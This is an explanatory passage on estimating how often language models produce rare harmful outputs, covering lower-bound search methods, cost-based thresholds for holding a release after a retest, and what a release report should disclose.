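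RARETRAP estimates how often a model shows a rare behavior, using only prompts and responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applied it to ten open-weight and two frontier models, but measured excessive use of computing resources, not harmful content. Testers also need ways to check such estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for very small probabilities, which still works when a method estimates zero. It tests the rule on the chance that a model ranks one particular token first, a much simpler event than a harmful answer.

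Nazeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully, rather than estimating that probability. Their method searches through the model's possible answers and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. If the judge labels outputs correctly, this total cannot exceed the true probability of harm. In their two main experiments, ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful outputs, so it could only place the probability between zero and an upper limit of 4% to 28%. Their method usually proved that the probability was above zero, but the highest lower bound was only about six in 10 million.

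A lower bound can show that the model is capable of harmful answers in a clean category, but it cannot show that the category is safe, because the search may have missed harmful answers. Each bound also applies to a single prompt, so the tester still needs a varied set of prompts to estimate the category's harm rate.

### How costs set the threshold

A mistaken retest result may delay a release unnecessarily or expose users to harm. The right cutoff depends on the relative severity of these two errors and on how likely the increase was before the retest.

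Suppose the true harm ratio is either 1 or 2.5. Let p be the probability of 2.5 before the retest, D the cost of a needless delay and M the cost of releasing the model with the raised rate. If the retest with 5,000 prompts produces n harmful outputs, the count is 2.5ⁿe^(−15) times as probable at the higher ratio as at the lower one. The expected cost of releasing then exceeds the expected cost of delay when

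[p / (1 − p)] × 2.5ⁿ × e^(−15) > D / M

This is the loss formula from Bogdan and colleagues, applied to the retest count. It gives these cutoffs for holding the release:

| Cost of a missed harm relative to a needless delay | Cutoff if p is 50% | Cutoff if p is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 17 | 19 |
| 10 times as high | 14 | 17 |
| 100 times as high | 12 | 14 |

The cutoff of 17 therefore suits a tester who considers both errors equally bad and an increase as likely as not. Even odds are reasonable for a category that has reached the first-pass cutoff of five. If one category in ten has a ratio of 2.5, about 54% of the categories that reach that first cutoff have actually become worse.

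If a harm is 100 times as bad as a delay, the cutoff falls to 12, and an unchanged category would fail the retest 30% of the time. Running more prompts is often better than accepting so many false alarms. With 10,000 prompts and a cutoff of 33, both error rates are below 0.5%.

The harm from releasing a worse model and the losses from delay are hard to estimate, but a rough calculation is better than a conventional 5% threshold. Suppose users send a million messages a month that resemble a category's prompts. An increase in the harmful rate from 0.2% to 0.5% would produce 3,000 extra harmful outputs a month until the developer noticed. Each one might do trivial harm if it is a rude joke and very serious harm if it helps someone commit violence. The losses from delay, including what users lose by waiting, are small if the retest takes only a few days. Developers benefit from an early release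 while users bear much of the harm, so someone outside the product team should review these estimates before the results arrive.

### What to put in the release report

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation for every category and see what would have changed the decision. Here is an example of an entry for one flagged category:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Exposure | First pass: 1,000 prompts, one output each. Retest: 5,000 new prompts, one output each |
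| Harmful outputs | 8, then 22 |
| Comparison | Previous model, ten outputs for each prompt; expected counts of 2 and 10 |
| Grader error | Catches 90% of harmful outputs; experts removed false flags from both models' results |
| Prior | Gamma(2, 2), from five earlier releases |
| Grouping | None |
| Raw harm ratio | 4.0, then 2.2 (95% interval for the retest: 1.4 to 3.3) |
| Shrunken harm ratio | 2.5, then 2.0 from the retest alone (EB05: 1.4) |
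| Rule set in advance | Retest at 5 harmful outputs; hold the release at 17 |
| Outcome | Release held |

The report should include clean categories, with the number of outputs and the upper limit on the rate for each. It should also give the number of distinct prompts, list any categories the tester left out of the shrinkage model, and count every retest, including those the model failed. For dangerous subjects, the developer can publish all of this without the prompts.

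If the developer gives an outside party a dated copy of the rule before the first run, readers can confirm that the threshold was not adjusted afterward. Williams and colleagues come close to this standard. They registered their hypotheses in advance, fixed their predictions for 20 categories of misbehavior before looking at the data from real use, and used the same graders for the predictions and the real-use data. They also disclosed that the predictions included a change to their method made after GPT-5.4's release. One of their hypotheses failed, because their predictions were not more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

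These results are also a reason to keep checking after release. For categories of prohibited content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's standard tests, built from prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, did so only 54% of the time. The comparison covers few categories, but it suggests that even a confirmed change on difficult test prompts may not match the change in ordinary use.
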